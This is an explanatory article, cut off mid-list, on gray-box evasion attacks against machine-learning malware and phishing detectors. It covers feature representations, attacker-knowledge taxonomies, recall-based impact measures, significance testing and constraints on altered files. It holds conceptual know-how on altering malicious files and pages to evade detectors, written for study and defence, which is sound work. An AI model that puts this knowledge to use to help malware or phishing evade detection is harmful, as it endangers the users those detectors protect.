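# Gray-box evasion attacks on malware and phishing classifiers

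## How feature-based detectors work and what a gray-box attacker knows

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal passwords, encrypt a victim's files for ransom or spread through a network. Phishing is a fraud in which a web page copies the login page of a bank or an employer and collects what visitors type. For a long time the main protection against both was a list of known bad files and addresses, but such lists go out of date quickly. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, cite an industry estimate of more than 1.5 million new phishing sites a month and point out that phishers keep moving their pages from site to site. Antivirus companies and researchers have therefore turned to machine learning. They train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new files or pages into malicious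 and benign, and that can flag ones nobody has listed.

Unlike most users of machine learning, defenders who run malware and phishing classifiers face people who want the classifier to be wrong. A malware author can alter a file until the detector labels it benign, as long as the file still does its damage. This is an evasion attack, and its chance of success depends a good deal on what the attacker knows about the detector. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows something about the properties that the detector measures but does not have the trained model.

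### From a file or page to a label

Most detectors in this literature classify a file or page using a fixed list of measured properties, called features, rather than its raw content. A program called a feature extractor measures each feature and encodes it as one or a few numbers, which together form the feature vector. The choice of features and their encoding is the feature representation. The classifier turns the vector into a score, often between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the defender, the detector labels the file or page malicious. Otherwise, it labels it benign.

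For Windows programs, the usual public example is EMBER, a feature format and dataset that Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth released in 2018. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes it as a benchmark and a standard feature definition for academic work. EMBER's features include a file's size, the number of functions it imports and exports, whether it has a digital signature, and statistics on its readable text. The extractor collects these without running the program, so the analysis is static. Dynamic detectors run the program and record its behaviour, mainly its calls to the operating system. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues consider this harder to disguise.

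Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated the format in *EMBER2024* and trained a detector on it. Their extractor turns each Windows program into a vector of 2,568 numbers. They labeled files using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They trained the detector with LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For a new file, each of the 500 trees follows a path of yes-or-no tests on single features in the vector and adds a small amount to a running total. The rescaled total is the file's score.

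Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. Joyce and colleagues tested their detector on files from the 12 weeks after the training period. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign files (the false-positive rate), it flagged 94.48% of malicious ones (the recall). The test set had 303,000 files of each class, so this amounts to roughly 3,000 false alarms and 16,700 missed malicious files, even without evasion attempts. Joyce and colleagues note that malware detection often requires a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which means the defender must raise the threshold. An attacker then doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to evade detection, so a detector's resistance to evasion depends on the threshold as well as the model.

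Phishing detectors work the same way but use fewer features. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian use 27, in three groups. Nine come from the web address, such as its length and the number of dots in it. Seven concern reputation, such as the age of the domain and its entry in the domain name system, the internet's address book. The other eleven come from the HTML, the code of the page, such as its links, forms and pop-up windows. For example, a page might imitate a bank from a domain registered last week. The extractor records a long address, a very young domain and a form that sends its contents elsewhere. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, might score the page 0.83 because 83% of its trees vote for phishing. With a threshold of 0.5, the browser blocks the page.

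### Evasion and the two spaces

An evasion attack changes only the input and leaves the detector as it is. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the detector learns to make mistakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. Which attack is possible depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls a malicious file can try to evade detection by changing it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who wants a detector to block a competitor's harmless app. That attacker does not control the app and has to influence the training instead. The two attacks can overlap when a detector keeps learning in use. If it accepts an evasive input as legitimate and then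 trains on it, the evasion also poisons the data. Rosenberg and colleagues still class this as evasion because the later effect is usually a by-product.

A second distinction concerns what exactly the attacker changes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects (programs, documents, pages) the problem space, and the set of feature vectors the feature space. The extractor is a function φ from the first to the second. It takes an object z and returns a vector of n numbers:

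φ(z) = x

Anyone with the extractor can easily compute the feature vector x from an object z, but recovering z from x is often impossible, for two reasons. First, different objects can share one vector. For example, two programs with the same counts and sizes may do quite different things. Second, some vectors match no object. A researcher can enter a size of 500 bytes and a count of 6,000 separate text strings into a vector, but nobody can build a file with both properties. Pierazzi and colleagues call the search for a real object that matches a desired vector the inverse feature-mapping problem.

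Changing one feature can also change others. An attacker who adds links to a page to change one count also lengthens the page's code, and the detector may measure that length too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. This is much less of a problem with images, because the features are the pixels themselves and almost any change to them still yields an image. That is one reason methods from image recognition do not carry over directly to files and web pages.

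Rosenberg and colleagues classify attacks by their output. A feature-vector attack produces only a modified list of numbers, and they regard it as usually hypothetical. An end-to-end attack produces a working file or page. Experiments in feature space can be large and exact, and they measure how a classifier responds to altered numbers. They don't show whether anyone could build working malware with those numbers, which is the problem of functional constraints.

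### White, black and gray boxes

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between.

The most precise version of this scheme comes from Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. They split the attacker's possible knowledge into four components: the training data D, the feature set X, the learning algorithm f, and the parameters w that the model has learned. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only a substitute of his own. Their main cases then look like this:

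- White-box: (D, X, f, w)
- Gray-box with substitute data: (D̂, X, f, ŵ)
- Gray-box with substitute data and a substitute algorithm: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)
- Black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

In both gray-box cases, the attacker collects data from a source similar to the defender's, trains a surrogate model on it, and designs changes that evade the surrogate. He hopes the changes also evade the real detector, a property called transferability. The last two lines differ only in the symbol for the features. On this account, an attacker who knows the features is gray-box even without the data, the algorithm or the parameters, and one who lacks the features too is black-box.

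The line between gray-box and black-box attacks is not sharp. Biggio and Roli argue that even a so-called black-box attacker needs some idea of what the system measures to choose a change that has any effect. For example, inserting code that never runs will not affect a malware detector that relies on run-time behaviour. They conclude that knowledge of the features may be "partial, but not completely absent". Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) make the same point about phishing in *Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets*.

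At the other end, the white-box case serves mainly as a worst case. Few real attackers have that much information, but a white-box attacker can do anything a gray-box attacker can do under the same limits. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore argues that defenders should prepare for the best possible white-box attack, since its effect bounds that of any gray-box attack with the same budget of changes. The argument is sound, but it gives only an upper bound, which may be well above what a partly informed attacker achieves.

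NIST uses the same three levels and defines the middle one broadly. Its examples of gray-box attackers include one who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. It also lists two common assumptions, that the attacker has data distributed like the training data and that he knows the feature representation. NIST considers the second important in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where feature extraction comes before training. A paper that uses the term "gray-box" could therefore mean any of these attackers. For a finer classification, NIST refers to the FAIL model by Suciu and colleagues, which rates an attacker on four separate scales: the features he can read (F), the algorithm he uses (A), the training instances he has (I), and his leverage (L), meaning the features he can modify.

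### One name for several attackers

Gray-box covers everything between black-box and white-box, so researchers define it differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) defines a gray-box attacker as one who has access to the classifier but knows nothing about the defence around it. Most malware researchers would consider that attacker close to white-box. Li and colleagues give knowledge of the training set or of the feature definitions as examples, though these are very different kinds of knowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues report that gray-box usually means knowing which features the classifier monitors, but they also apply the term to attackers who can see the detector's confidence score as well as its label. They add a fourth level above white-box, the transparent box, for an attacker who also knows the defences. NIST counts that attacker as white-box.

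The term "black-box" is also used inconsistently. Suciu and colleagues found one earlier paper whose black-box attacker knew the full feature representation and another whose black-box attacker had only the raw data. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) concludes that any paper on a gray-box attack has to state what the attacker does and does not know.

Four studies of malware and phishing define gray-box knowledge very differently. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian measure it by the share of the detector's features that the attacker has guessed correctly. In *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues, 2021), the attacker knows only the features and their preprocessing, and cannot see the target's outputs. Gressel and colleagues assume the attacker knows the features and their average values. In *Adversarial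 Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020), a study of Android malware, the attacker knows almost everything except the final model and its defense.

| Study | Features | Training data | Learning algorithm | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (phishing) | A share, from none to all | Not part of the definition | Not needed | Not part of the definition |
| Boutsikas and colleagues (Windows malware) | All, with preprocessing | Unknown; attacker has other files from the same dataset | Unknown | Unknown |
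| Gressel and colleagues (phishing) | All | Average feature values, at least | Unknown | Unknown |
| Li and Li (Android malware) | All, with the extraction method | Known | Known | Unknown, as are any defences |

The attacker in Li and Li's study has the same data, features and algorithm as the defender, so he could train a near copy of an undefended detector. The main thing he lacks is the defence. The attacker in Boutsikas and colleagues' study has to work without the algorithm, the training files or any feedback. Both papers use the term "gray-box", but a success rate from the first setting is weak evidence of how well the second attacker would do.

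Even the weaker settings give the attacker more knowledge than their short descriptions suggest. Boutsikas and colleagues trained the target on about 600,000 files from the training part of EMBER, and the attacker's surrogate on 60% of the roughly 200,000 files in its test part. The two sets share no files, but a single project gathered and labelled both, so the attacker in effect has data distributed like the defender's, which NIST lists as a separate assumption. The attacker also shares the target's preprocessing, including how it scales numerical features, fills in missing values, and compresses the names of imported libraries and functions into 1,024 and 8,192 positions. This is much more than knowing only that a detector looks at imports.

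Gressel and colleagues make two different assumptions about what the attacker knows. In the summary, he needs the average value of each feature; in the threat model section, he knows "the dataset". Their main phishing dataset has 52 features and 348,739 pages. The averages for the two classes are 104 numbers, which an outsider could estimate from pages he collected himself. Getting the defender's own data would take a leak or an insider. The method also ranks the features by importance, which requires labelled examples. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but under it the attacker's averages and rankings would be estimates.

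Apruzzese and Subrahmanian define the ends of their scale differently from the others. They call an attacker who knows all the features white-box and one who knows none black-box. But their attacker never needs to know which classifier the defender runs, so under Biggio and Roli's scheme even an attacker who knows every feature is still gray-box. The feature scale is useful because experimenters can quantify and vary how much a gray-box attacker knows. However, it measures only knowledge of the features and counts them all equally, although a detector may depend heavily on a few.

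### Why an attacker might know the features, and why he might be wrong

An attacker can look up the features of a detector built on a public format. Joyce and colleagues released the EMBER2024 feature vectors, the code that extracts them and 14 trained classifiers. They report that researchers have broadly adopted the EMBER format for static detection of Windows malware, and they count more than 600 citations of the original paper from over 350 institutions. Phishing research is similarly open. Gressel and colleagues picked their 52 features because earlier papers commonly use them, and several public phishing datasets contain only feature vectors. An attacker who reads the literature could reasonably list the features a phishing detector is likely to use. Rosenberg and colleagues accordingly consider gray-box knowledge a reasonable assumption in cybersecurity and white-box knowledge an unreasonable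 one.

The features of published detectors are public, but according to Suciu and colleagues, security companies often keep features secret rather than algorithms. A commercial malware detector may combine a known architecture and known features, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score that the company computes from its customers' machines. The attacker then knows only some of the features and may not know how many are missing. He may also know that a feature exists but be unable to compute its value, for instance when it comes from a proprietary analysis tool. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian concede that they do not cover attacks on custom classifiers, which their owners often keep secret.

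An attacker's knowledge of a detector's features can become outdated. The second version of the EMBER format had 2,381 numbers per file, and the third has 2,568. The third version uses fewer features for the names of a program's sections, searches for 76 text patterns where earlier versions searched for a handful, and adds 88 features that record errors and warnings from reading the file. It also uses a different software library to parse Windows programs. Both versions are public, so an attacker can study either, but it is harder to find out which one a given target uses, if it uses EMBER at all.

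An attacker can wrongly believe that a detector uses certain features. The share of features known does not reflect these mistakes, because it is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of features in the detector. In practice, the attacker may waste effort changing properties that the detector ignores, or those changes may affect other properties that it does measure.

An attacker may know a feature without being able to change it, which is why the FAIL model separates leverage from feature knowledge. A phisher writes the page's code and chooses its address from the available domains, but cannot make a week-old domain ten years old. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian are not entirely consistent on this point. They treat all 27 features as easy for an expert to manipulate when describing their attacks, but when presenting their defence they say that altering some reputation features would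 require breaking into the servers that hold the domain records. The second statement is more convincing, and it means that an attacker who knows all 27 features may still control only some of them.

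## Measuring an attack by the drop in recall

Researchers measure the effect of an attack by experiment, because knowing a detector's features does not guarantee evasion. They run the detector on a set of malicious inputs, alter the inputs, and run it again. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, treat such an experiment as a what-if analysis. Ordinary tests assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but attackers deliberately break that assumption, so the designer has to simulate attacks in advance. In their framework, which first appeared in 2014, the designer states whether the attack changes the proportions of malicious and benign inputs, what share of each class it alters, and how it changes the features. In a standard evasion experiment, the proportions stay the same and the attacker alters only the malicious inputs.

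### Why recall and not accuracy

A detector's decisions on a labelled test set fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are malicious inputs that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious inputs that it misses. False positives (FP) are benign inputs that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign inputs that it lets through. Two rates follow from these counts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

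false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Recall is calculated only from malicious inputs, and the false-positive rate only from benign ones. An evasion attack doesn't alter the benign inputs, so if the model and its threshold also stay fixed, the false-positive rate doesn't change. The whole effect of the attack appears in recall, which is the reason Apruzzese and Subrahmanian give for using it. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) also alter only the malicious apps when they simulate attacks on an Android malware detector.

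Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, mixes the two classes. If p is the malicious share of the test set, then:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate)

An evasion attack lowers accuracy by p times the drop in recall, where p is the fraction of inputs that are malicious. When malicious inputs are rare, accuracy barely changes. A detector that flags nothing can also have high accuracy. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives the example of 100 pieces of code, one of them vulnerable. A model that labels them all secure is 99% accurate.

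Many papers report the F1 score instead, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious. F1 ignores true negatives, but it still depends on the class mix. With a for the number of benign inputs per malicious one:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + a × false-positive rate)

F1 depends mainly on recall when there are few benign inputs, but *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) points out that, for detectors in general, it depends mainly on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate when there are many. The table below applies the formulas to a detector with a 1% false-positive rate whose recall falls from 0.90 to 0.63.

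| Benign inputs per malicious input | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.945 → 0.810 | 0.942 → 0.768 |
| 99 | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.989 → 0.986 | 0.623 → 0.481 |

The same attack lowers accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on a balanced test set and by about 0.3 points on one with 1% malicious inputs.

### Impact and attack success rate

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious files and the detector flags 900 of them, a recall of 0.90. The attacker then alters all 1,000. The detector now misses 300 of the 900 files it had flagged, but it flags 30 of the 100 it had missed, because the changes happen to make them look more suspicious. It catches 600 + 30 = 630 files in total, so recall under attack is 0.63.

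The absolute drop in recall is 0.27. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian divide the drop by the starting value and call the result the impact of the attack:

impact = (recall before − recall under attack) / recall before

Here the impact is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30, so the detector has lost 30% of its detections. The paper's definition allows any performance measure in place of recall. Its example is an F1 score that falls from 80% to 60%, an impact of 0.25. An impact calculated from F1 depends on the class mix, as F1 itself does. For the attack in the table, it would be 0.18 with equal classes and 0.23 with 99 benign inputs per malicious one.

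The attack success rate counts only the files that the detector flagged before the attack. It is 300 / 900, or 0.333. Write d for the number of files flagged before the attack, e for those that then escape, and c for those that the detector newly catches:

impact = (e − c) / d

attack success rate = e / d

The two measures differ by c / d, so they are equal when no altered file goes from missed to caught. This is always the case if the attacker alters only files that the detector originally caught. Impact is negative when c is larger than e. If 50 files escaped and the detector newly caught 80, recall would rise to 0.93 and the impact would be −0.03, but the success rate would be 0.06.

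Apruzzese and Subrahmanian measured negative impacts, for instance with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on one of their four datasets. They attributed this to poor training, which made the classifier rate the altered pages as more malicious than the originals. It had detected only 70% of phishing pages before the attack, so there were many missed pages that it could detect once they were altered. When recall starts at 0.99, there are very few such pages, so impact and success rate are nearly equal.

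The choice between the two measures depends on whether the attacker can see the detector's output. An attacker who cannot see it won't know when a change has made the detector catch a file it would have missed, so impact, which counts these cases, is the better measure. An attacker who can test both versions of a file will keep the one that evades detection, so these cases should not count.

Impact also does not show a detector's recall before the attack. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 and a fall from 0.45 to 0.30 both have an impact of one third, but the detectors then miss 40% and 70% of malicious files. Some detectors start even lower, such as one classifier in Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's tests that found only 31.9% of phishing pages without any attack. Readers therefore need the recall under attack as well as the impact.

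### Other denominators

Researchers use different denominators to calculate attack success. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, attacked detectors built on EMBER features and reported an evasion rate, the number of altered files that evaded the detector divided by the number of all files submitted to it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a paper on how researchers test the robustness of classifiers, defined attack success as the share of the whole dataset that the model gets wrong within a given limit on the changes, so a file that evaded the detector before the attack and still does counts as a success. The worked example then yields five figures.

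| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop in recall | 0.90 − 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Impact | 0.27 / 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate, over files flagged before the attack | 300 / 900 | 0.333 |
| Evasion rate, over all submitted files | 300 / 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Share of all malicious files missed under attack | 370 / 1,000 | 0.37 |

The match between the impact and the evasion rate is a coincidence of these numbers.

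The choice of denominator can make a large difference. For a malware family called Strab, Jurečková and colleagues report a recall of 0.89 before the attack and an evasion rate of 77.36%. These figures fit a test set of 53 malicious files, of which the detector flagged 47 before the attack. After the attack, it missed 41 of those 47. Dividing 41 by the 47 files flagged before the attack, instead of by all 53, gives a success rate of 87%.

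Their recall figures need even more care, because the test set under attack keeps the original files beside the altered copies, and the detector still catches the originals. For another family, Mokes, recall falls only from 1.00 to 0.51, although 95.83% of the altered files evade the detector. On the copies alone, recall would be about 0.04 and the impact would be 0.96, about twice the 0.49 calculated from the published recall.

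### The same threshold and the same files

Because recall depends on the threshold, comparing detectors' recall means little unless they have the same false-positive rate. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's results before any attack include an extreme case. One version of their naive Bayes classifier found 70.0% of the phishing pages in a public dataset and flagged 4.6% of benign pages. Another version, trained on transformed features, found 92.7% of the phishing pages but flagged 59.9% of benign ones.

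The usual remedy is to compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate. The researcher sets each detector's threshold to produce that rate on benign files, then measures recall. Demontis and colleagues use a rate of 1%. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, use 0.5%, 1% and 2% to compare nine versions of a Windows malware detector that adapts each month to new malware. They set all the thresholds on one shared collection of benign files, so the chosen rate holds exactly only for that collection. Because the benign files have no collection dates, they had to assume that benign software does not change over time.

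Even at equal false-positive rates, two detectors' attack success rates may not be comparable, because each rate covers only the malicious files that the detector flagged before the attack, and the detectors flag different files. Suppose detector A flags 900 of 1,000 malicious files and misses 300 of them under attack, while detector B flags 600 and misses 120. The attack success rate is 33% for A and 20% for B. B's rate may be lower because B flagged only the most blatant malware. On those same 600 files, A might have missed just 60, or 10%. A also has higher recall under attack, at 0.60 compared with 0.48 for B.

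To avoid this, Li, Akil and Bertino attacked only what they call the common malware set, the files that all nine detectors flag at a given false-positive rate. Every success rate then has the same denominator, but the sample is small and unusual. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the common set for September 2024 contained only 54 of the 1,337 malicious files collected that month, so a single file changes a success rate by almost two percentage points. At 2%, the thresholds are lower, so all nine detectors flag more of the same files and the September set grows to 317.

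The sample is also biased. The detector with the lowest recall largely determines which files are included, and Li, Akil and Bertino acknowledge that only the most confidently detected malware remains. Such files tend to score well above the threshold, so an attacker has to lower their scores further, and the success rates are probably lower than they would be on all the malware each detector flags. The rates also depend on which detectors are compared, since adding one weak detector would shrink the set and could change every figure. Because the set changes with the false-positive rate, a difference between the results at 0.5% and 2% may be partly due to the change in files. The common set is useful for ranking the nine detectors, but it gives a poor estimate of how much malware would get past any of them.

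### Curves of recall against attack strength

A single recall figure describes an attack at only one limit on the attacker's changes. Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack may do well at one limit and badly at others, so a comparison at one limit can mislead. The alternative is to repeat the experiment at several limits and plot the results. Demontis and colleagues plot recall at a 1% false-positive rate against the number of features that the attacker may change. Under an attack with full knowledge of the model, the recall of their standard detector fell to 60% after two changes, while a version designed for security reached the same level only after fifteen. The gap between the two detectors was wide at two changes but might have disappeared at a very high limit.

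Demontis and colleagues also reduce the curve to one number. They average the recall over every limit from one change up to a maximum M:

security = (recall with 1 change + … + recall with M changes) / M

The average is convenient for tuning a detector, but very different recall curves can have the same average. Suppose one detector has recall of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after one, two, three and four changes, and another has 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05. Both average 0.5, but the second detector is much better against an attacker who can make two changes and much worse against one who can make three. The average also depends on M, which the researcher chooses.

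Cinà and colleagues raise the related objection that areas under such curves are not comparable between models with different starting accuracy. A model that starts with higher accuracy has a larger area even if it loses performance at the same rate. Dividing each curve by its starting value removes this dependence. For recall, the resulting curve is one minus the impact, which again does not show how good the detector was at the start.

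The right quantity for the horizontal axis is less obvious for malware than for images. In image research, the change should be small enough that a person still sees the same object. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that malware has no such limit. A file that is still malicious after an attacker changes 1,000 bytes is valid malware, and malware authors already produce many variants by encrypting or repacking their files. The study still reports success by the number of bytes changed, as a rough scale of difficulty, because its attacks eventually succeed against every undefended model and larger changes make evasion easier.

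The effect of a gray-box attack can be plotted against how much the attacker knows. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian test attackers who know and change between 10% and 70% of the features, in steps of ten percentage points. At each step they repeat the attack ten times with different features and report the average impact. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one choice of features, but it hides how much the impact varies with that choice. An average impact of 0.30 could come from ten attacks with similar impacts, or from three that defeat the detector completely and seven that do nothing.

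### A drop measured on two different test sets

A before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the attack only if nothing else changes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained two classifiers, one based on word frequencies and one on DistilBERT, a small language model. Their ordinary test set had 16,451 emails from the same six sources as the training data. Their adversarial test set had 275 emails from an earlier project, 163 phishing and 112 legitimate. For both classifiers, accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower on the adversarial set, a difference they call the robustness drop. Some of that drop may come from other differences between the two sets of emails.

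| Classifier | Accuracy | Phishing recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 98.59% → 64.00% | 98.73% → 87.12% | 1.57% → 69.64% |
| DistilBERT | 99.04% → 63.64% | 98.78% → 90.80% | 0.68% → 75.89% |

Most of the loss comes from legitimate emails flagged as phishing. The word-frequency classifier made 99 errors on the adversarial set, and 78 of them were of this kind. DistilBERT made 100 errors, including 85 false positives. Evasion cannot raise a fixed detector's false-positive rate, because the attacker controls only the phishing emails. The increase must come from the legitimate emails in the adversarial set, which either differ from those in the first set or went through the same rewriting tools as the phishing.

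If the false-positive rates had not changed, the two classifiers' accuracy on the adversarial set would have been about 92% and 94%, a drop of five to seven points. Measured by recall, the impacts are 0.12 and 0.08. Even these figures are uncertain, because the 163 phishing emails are not altered versions of those in the ordinary test, and some might have evaded detection in their original wording. Measuring the attack's effect would require the recall on those 163 emails before they were rewritten.

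Ahmed and Pourmoafi's comparison between the two classifiers is better supported, since both were tested on the same 275 emails. The accuracies differ by one email, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi rightly decline to call either classifier more robust. They also note that so many false alarms would be a serious burden for a security team. However, the false alarms show how the classifiers handle unfamiliar email, and an evasion experiment would not have produced that finding.

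### Testing whether a drop is more than chance

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian tested 13 classifiers on four datasets, which gives 52 pairs of recall values for each attack, one before and one after. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. The test ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring their sign, and then sums the ranks of the falls and the rises separately. If the attack had no systematic effect, a difference of any size would be as likely to be a rise as a fall, and the two sums would tend to be similar. The p-value is the probability of sums at least as unequal as the observed ones if there were no effect.

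Suppose an attack lowers the recall of four detectors by 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30 and raises that of a fifth by 0.02. The rise is the smallest change and has rank 1, so the ranks sum to 14 for the falls and 1 for the rise. If the attack had no effect, all 32 combinations of signs for the five differences would be equally likely. Four of them are at least this lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Even five falls would give a p-value of 0.0625, so this test can't produce a significant result with only five detectors.

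With 52 pairs, Apruzzese and Subrahmanian found a statistically significant drop for every attack. The highest p-value was 0.00003, for an attacker who knows 10% of the features. But a p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop, and that attack's average impact ranged from 3% to 18%, depending on the dataset. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Thirteen classifiers trained on the same pages tend to make similar mistakes, so the evidence is weaker than 52 separate experiments would provide.

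Running several tests increases the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the probability that at least one is significant by chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps this probability at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian use it when they compare ordinary classifiers with ones hardened by their own defence. They run one test on each of four datasets, using 130 pairs per test (13 classifiers and ten attacks), and lower the threshold to 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. The same correction for the ten attacks on undefended classifiers would give a threshold of 0.005, and the p-values for those attacks are all well below it.

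They go wrong when a test finds no significant difference. To check whether the defence harms detection without attacks, they compare the 52 recall values with and without it and get a p-value of 0.37, and 0.23 for F1. They conclude that the two groups are statistically equivalent and the loss negligible. But a high p-value only means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be just as compatible with a difference that matters, especially when large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the rank sums, as they did here. With the defence, the recall of logistic regression on one dataset fell from 0.946 to 0.723, while that of naive Bayes on another rose from 0.485 to 0.913.

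To support a claim of equivalence, a researcher must choose the largest acceptable difference before the test, for example 0.01 in recall, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The test would apply only to the average over all the classifiers, so even if it showed equivalence, a defender who runs logistic regression would still lose more than a fifth of their detections on that dataset.

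## Formal analysis of constraints, costs and limits

A drop in recall means little unless the altered inputs are still malicious. An experimenter can reduce recall to zero by erasing every suspicious value from the feature vectors, but the new vectors may describe harmless files or no files. Researchers therefore specify which changes an attacker may make. Some also ask what those changes would cost and whether a detector could withstand all of them.

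### Constraints on feature vectors

The simplest functional constraints are bounds on each feature. Let x be the original vector and δ the change, so that the altered vector is x + δ. Pierazzi and colleagues write the constraint for software as

lower bound ≤ δ ≤ upper bound

and apply it feature by feature. If both bounds are zero, the attacker cannot change the feature. If only the lower bound is zero, the feature can rise but not fall.

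In principle, the bounds should come from real files. Li and Li start with the set of changes to a file that preserve its malicious function. For each change, they subtract the original feature vector from the altered one. These differences are exactly the changes the attacker can make in feature space. But computing them all would require building every altered file, so researchers usually choose a plausible range for each feature instead.

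*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) allows its attacker to raise features but not lower them, because it is easy to make a file larger or add calls to the operating system, but hard to remove anything without breaking the program. In one of its datasets, BODMAS, only 17 features can change. The experimenters scale each feature to between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest value in the initial training data, and cap changed values at 1. A real file can exceed that maximum, so the cap is a convenience and isn't needed to keep the program working.

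In the other dataset, which covers Android apps, each of the 16,978 features is either present or absent. The attacker can change only the 200 or 1,000 features that matter most for classification. This limit doesn't account for how easily someone could change a feature in a real app, so the permitted list could include features that no attacker can alter and leave out ones that are easy to change.

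The rule that attackers only insert things is a simplification, as Li, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*. Their attackers can also remove features. They also describe a dataset whose features record single system calls and sequences of two or three. With features like these, inserting a call can lower a feature. If a program makes call A and then call B, inserting call C between them raises the features for C, for the pairs A–C and C–B, and for the triple A–C–B, but it removes the pair A–B.

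An increase-only rule suits simple counts, but it misdescribes proportions as well as sequences. For example, EMBER includes each character's share of a file's readable text, and adding text made of other characters lowers that share. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) consider such features fragile for this reason.

Bounds also miss dependencies between features. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structure constraints, which concern the type and range of a single feature, from relation constraints, which concern several features together. It gives an example of a phishing vector that violates both. The vector violates a structure constraint because it has the value 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature. It violates a relation constraint because it describes a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other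 sites. Each percentage is possible alone, but no page can have both. Li and Li acknowledge this weakness of bounds, although dependencies barely affected their attacks because most of their Android features were independent.

Writing relation constraints by hand takes expertise in each field, so Ben-Tov and colleagues infer them from data. Their software searches for combinations of values that almost never occur, and accepts a rule if at most 1% of the training samples break it. They judge a set of rules by its completeness, the share of genuine samples that satisfy it, and its soundness, the share of impossible samples that it excludes. They first tested this on records from a bank's marketing campaign, where they could create impossible samples by breaking known rules. A set of 5,000 inferred rules had 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness. An older method produced 51,000 rules with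 99.1% completeness but only 7.9% soundness, so most of the impossible samples satisfied all of its rules.

### From a vector to a working object

A feature-space attack produces a vector, and the attacker then needs a real file or page that matches it. Li and Li explicitly assume that the attacker can turn the altered vector back into a file. Without this assumption, they write, the evasive example "only exists in theory". *DeepTrust* (2025) makes the same point about Android apps described by up to 1,461,078 binary features. The benchmark it uses has a separate track for attacks that modify the apps themselves.

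Pierazzi and colleagues place the constraints on the object instead of the vector. They ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to specify four conditions:

- Available transformations: the changes that the attacker can make automatically, for instance adding code but not removing it.
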